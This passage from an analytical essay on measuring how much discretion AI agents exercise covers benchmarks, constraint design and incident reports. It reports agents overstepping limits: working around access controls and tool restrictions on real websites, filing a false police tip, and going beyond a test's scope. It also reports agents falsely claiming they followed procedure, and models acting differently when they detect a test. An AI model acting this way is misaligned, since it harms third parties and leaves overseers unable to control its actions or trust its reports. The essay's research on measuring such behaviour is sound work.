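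In another task, the handbook barred the agent from sending an insurer a request based on laboratory results more than six months old. The results were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

A coder would count both rules as constraints, but neither stopped the forbidden action. GPT-5.5 had the relevant facts and treated the vice president's order as sufficient, while Gemini never looked at the results. Better access to the facts might have helped Gemini but wouldn't have helped GPT-5.5.

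The pass rates don't directly measure how much freedom agents take. About 72 percent of the criteria check whether the agent did something the handbook required, and an agent that forgets to file a ticket hasn't gained any useful discretion. The other 28 percent check for forbidden actions, including changes to records outside the task. A pass rate for those criteria alone would come closer to measuring actual discretion.

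Strict grading also makes compliance look worse than it usually is. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9 percent to about 46 percent. But they point out that the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval. The tasks also include deliberate conflicts between a request and the handbook, which are probably less common in ordinary office work.

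Nearly every failed attempt that Panavas and colleagues read ended with a confident claim that the agent had followed the handbook. This weakens one of the purchasing agent's six constraints, the weekly report to the finance team. If the agent writes the report from its own account of what it did, the report could omit the violations it is supposed to reveal. A report that software generates from the order records would be a stronger constraint, but it would get the same score on the index.

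### The October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites when it met limits its users hadn't expected it to pass. The cases included running commands on a server, reaching data behind an access control or a fee, getting past limits on a web-reading tool, and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four security incidents.

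These restrictions fell between pure rules and complete barriers. They would have stopped an agent that gave up when its first attempt failed, but they didn't stop one that looked for another way. The effect of such a restriction therefore depends on the agent's skill and persistence, and a more capable agent may have more freedom under the same configuration. The website owners had also set some of the limits, so even a complete copy of the configuration might not have included those limits.

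In one case, an AI agent had very broad authority. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and that on 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. An index could reasonably have given this task a high discretion score, but that score wouldn't have predicted a false police tip.

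Anthropic found the cases during a review that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026), *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*. Sizov adds that Anthropic considered its alignment training insufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. If so, clearer instructions might not have prevented the behaviour. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling the agents.

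The report's examples can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate for a more serious case. The UK government's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had allowed the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

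That is 21 percent of runs, but with only 43 runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. Someone who watched a single run would most likely have seen no such action and concluded that the model stayed within its limits. Measuring an agent's actual discretion therefore takes many runs, even of a single configuration.

### When written principles conflict or don't apply

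An agent can follow its instructions and still have a lot of freedom, because instructions conflict or fail to settle a question. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how often this happens when people or models judge chatbot responses. It used 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and two public datasets of paired responses to the same prompt. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, better followed each principle.

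If at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, the principles settled the choice. If some principles favoured one response and some the other, the judge had to decide which principle mattered more. If no principle favoured either response, the judge had unconstrained discretion. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

Unlike the discretion index, which counts clauses, this method counts cases. The difference would matter for the purchasing agent if its configuration required it to choose both the cheapest supplier and the fastest. The two instructions conflict only when the cheapest supplier isn't the fastest, and a coder can't tell from the text whether that happens once a year or in half of all orders.

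Buyl and colleagues also estimated how strongly each person or model prioritised each principle, using the same kind of formula as Lowande and Shipan's survey of experts. They then compared each model's ranking with the ranking implied by the human judgments. A random ranking would put about 50 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human ranking. GPT-4o reversed 35 percent of pairs in one collection and 25 percent in the other, while DeepSeek-V3 reversed 53 and 16 percent. The same principles can therefore lead to very different results depending on the model and the cases.

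When the principles agreed, human judges also chose against them in 28.9 percent of cases in one collection and 14 to 20 percent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which seems too harsh. Neither collection came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 principles from another project, and the judges may have had good reasons outside that list. The researchers also used GPT-4o to determine when the principles agreed, so some of the apparent human errors may have been GPT-4o's.

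The study also suggests that training may not transfer people's priorities to a model. Buyl and colleagues first trained reward models, which score responses, on the human choices. One reward model ranked only 14 percent of pairs of principles differently from the human ranking in the first collection. They then used reward models to train a small chat model, Llama-3 8B. The chat model differed from the human ranking on 71 percent of pairs, about the same as before the training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training changed how the model wrote responses, while the researchers tested how it chose between existing ones.

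### Model updates

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even if its configuration stays the same. In Panavas and colleagues' tests, which used the same handbooks for every model, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 18.9 percent of attempts and the later Claude Fable 5 passed 34.2 percent, both at their default settings. But Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 5.0 percent at its high reasoning setting, down from 11.2 percent for the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash at the same setting. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since there were only 65 tasks.

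The size of the change also depends on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report, gives a failure rate of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 on one test and 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. On another test, which measured destructive actions in coding sessions, the rate was 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6 and 18 to 25 percent for Mythos Preview. A researcher therefore couldn't correct old scores for a model update by multiplying them all by the same number.

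The closest equivalent in government would be replacing every official in an agency overnight while leaving its statute unchanged. A researcher comparing the agency before and after would struggle to separate the effect of the new officials from that of any new law passed at the same time.

Suppose the company updates its purchasing agent's model on the same day that it adds the rule about asking before substituting a product. The table uses invented figures to show how often the agent would substitute a product without asking under each combination of model and configuration.

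| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 60% | 50% |
| With the rule | 40% | 5% |

The company would be wrong to credit the rule with the whole fall in unauthorised substitutions from 60 to 5 percent. The rule would have lowered the rate by 20 points with the old model, compared with 45 points with the new one. Because the rule's effect depends on the model, there is no single correct way to divide the 55-point fall between them.

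The index can't detect any of this. Without the rule, the configuration has 19 provisions and five kinds of constraint, so it scores 0.246. With the rule, it scores 0.200, whichever model the company uses.

Model updates could also distort studies of trends. If newer models make sensible choices without detailed instructions, companies may delete rules they no longer need. The average score would rise, and a researcher might report that companies were giving their agents more freedom, even if the agents behaved as before. The reverse could happen if companies added rules to restrain more capable models.

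Researchers can deal with updates by recording the exact model version with each score and running a fixed set of tasks on both the old and new models while the old one is still available. A fixed set of tasks can become less informative once it is well known. For example, Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its earlier tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, but behaviour on a published scenario may improve more than behaviour in untested situations.

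### Testing the link directly

Researchers can measure the link between text and behaviour much more directly for AI agents than for government agencies. Software can log every action an agent takes. A study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, and the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four it had found. Researchers can also reset an agent's environment and rerun the same task. They can assign constraints at random, which avoids the problem that legislatures tend to put the tightest constraints on agencies they distrust.

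A simple test would change one constraint and hold everything else fixed. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for printer paper that is out of stock. Researchers run this request 200 times without the rule about substitutions, 200 times with the written rule, and 200 times with a check that blocks any substitution the employee hasn't approved. They use the same model version throughout and record the final action in each run. The results might look like this:

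| Final action | No rule | Written rule | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute without asking | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the employee | 20% | 85% | 90% |
| Wait for new stock | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Cancel the request | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Effective number of actions | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Discretion index | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The effective number of actions measures how widely the agent's choices are spread:

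N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is the share of runs that end in one of the k possible actions. N would be 4 if the agent took four actions equally often, and 1 if it always took the same one. Here the rule and the barrier both narrow the agent's choices sharply, but only the barrier stops unauthorised substitutions completely.

But a narrow range of actions doesn't prove that a constraint is working. An agent with complete freedom might order the same brand of paper every time out of habit. A similar problem arises with agencies that would have made the same decisions without oversight.

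Researchers can test whether the rule restrains the agent, or whether the agent would have acted the same way without it, by giving the agent a reason to break the rule. In half of the runs, the employee could say that the paper is needed within an hour. If unauthorised substitutions rose from 50 to 80 percent without the rule but stayed near 5 percent with it, the rule would be restraining the agent. If they rose to 30 percent despite the rule but stayed at zero with the barrier, the test would show that pressure weakens the rule but not the barrier.

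Testing the index itself would require many configurations. Researchers could score 100 configurations for purchasing agents and run each one on the same requests. If the index has predictive validity, agents with higher scores should use a wider range of actions and respond more to changes in what they have reason to do. Researchers should also compare the index with cruder predictors, such as the number of tools an agent has. If that number predicted behaviour just as well, there would be little reason to code delegations and constraints.

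The researchers would have to record the steps an agent takes as well as the result. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of 50 long tasks based on work at a payments company, was designed partly because a test of final success can miss rules the agent broke along the way. The record would have to come from a log, because an agent's own account of what it did can be false. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), with 555 tasks in nine areas of business, gives the example of an agent that claims to have issued a refund but never used the refund tool.

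### What such a test can miss

Rare behaviour is the hardest to measure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in under 0.01 percent of responses. A researcher who saw no violations in 200 runs could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. A test could therefore estimate an agent's everyday discretion well and still miss a rare action that does serious harm.

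Searching records of real use would help, but a search can miss things too. Anthropic's first scan for security incidents found three in about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Outside researchers would have more trouble, because companies hold the logs. Even Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into complete sessions.

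Tests also tend to leave out the people who would normally supervise the agent. In Panavas and colleagues' tests, nobody was there to interrupt, and the instructions barred the agent from asking for clarification. Claude Code often asks for clarification when people use it on difficult work, so a test like this could make an agent look freer than it would be in an office, or less free if real users routinely approved whatever it proposed.

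The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. A model that detects an artificial scenario might follow a rule that it would break in real use. A model might also treat a real system as part of an exercise and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

After the four security incidents, Anthropic examined the second possibility by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour. But the transcript came from a security exercise, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

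Researchers could apply the same method to the purchasing agent by running each request with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company name. Matching results would give them more reason to trust the test. They still couldn't be sure they had removed every sign the model might recognise, so they would need to compare the test results with logs from the agent's real work.
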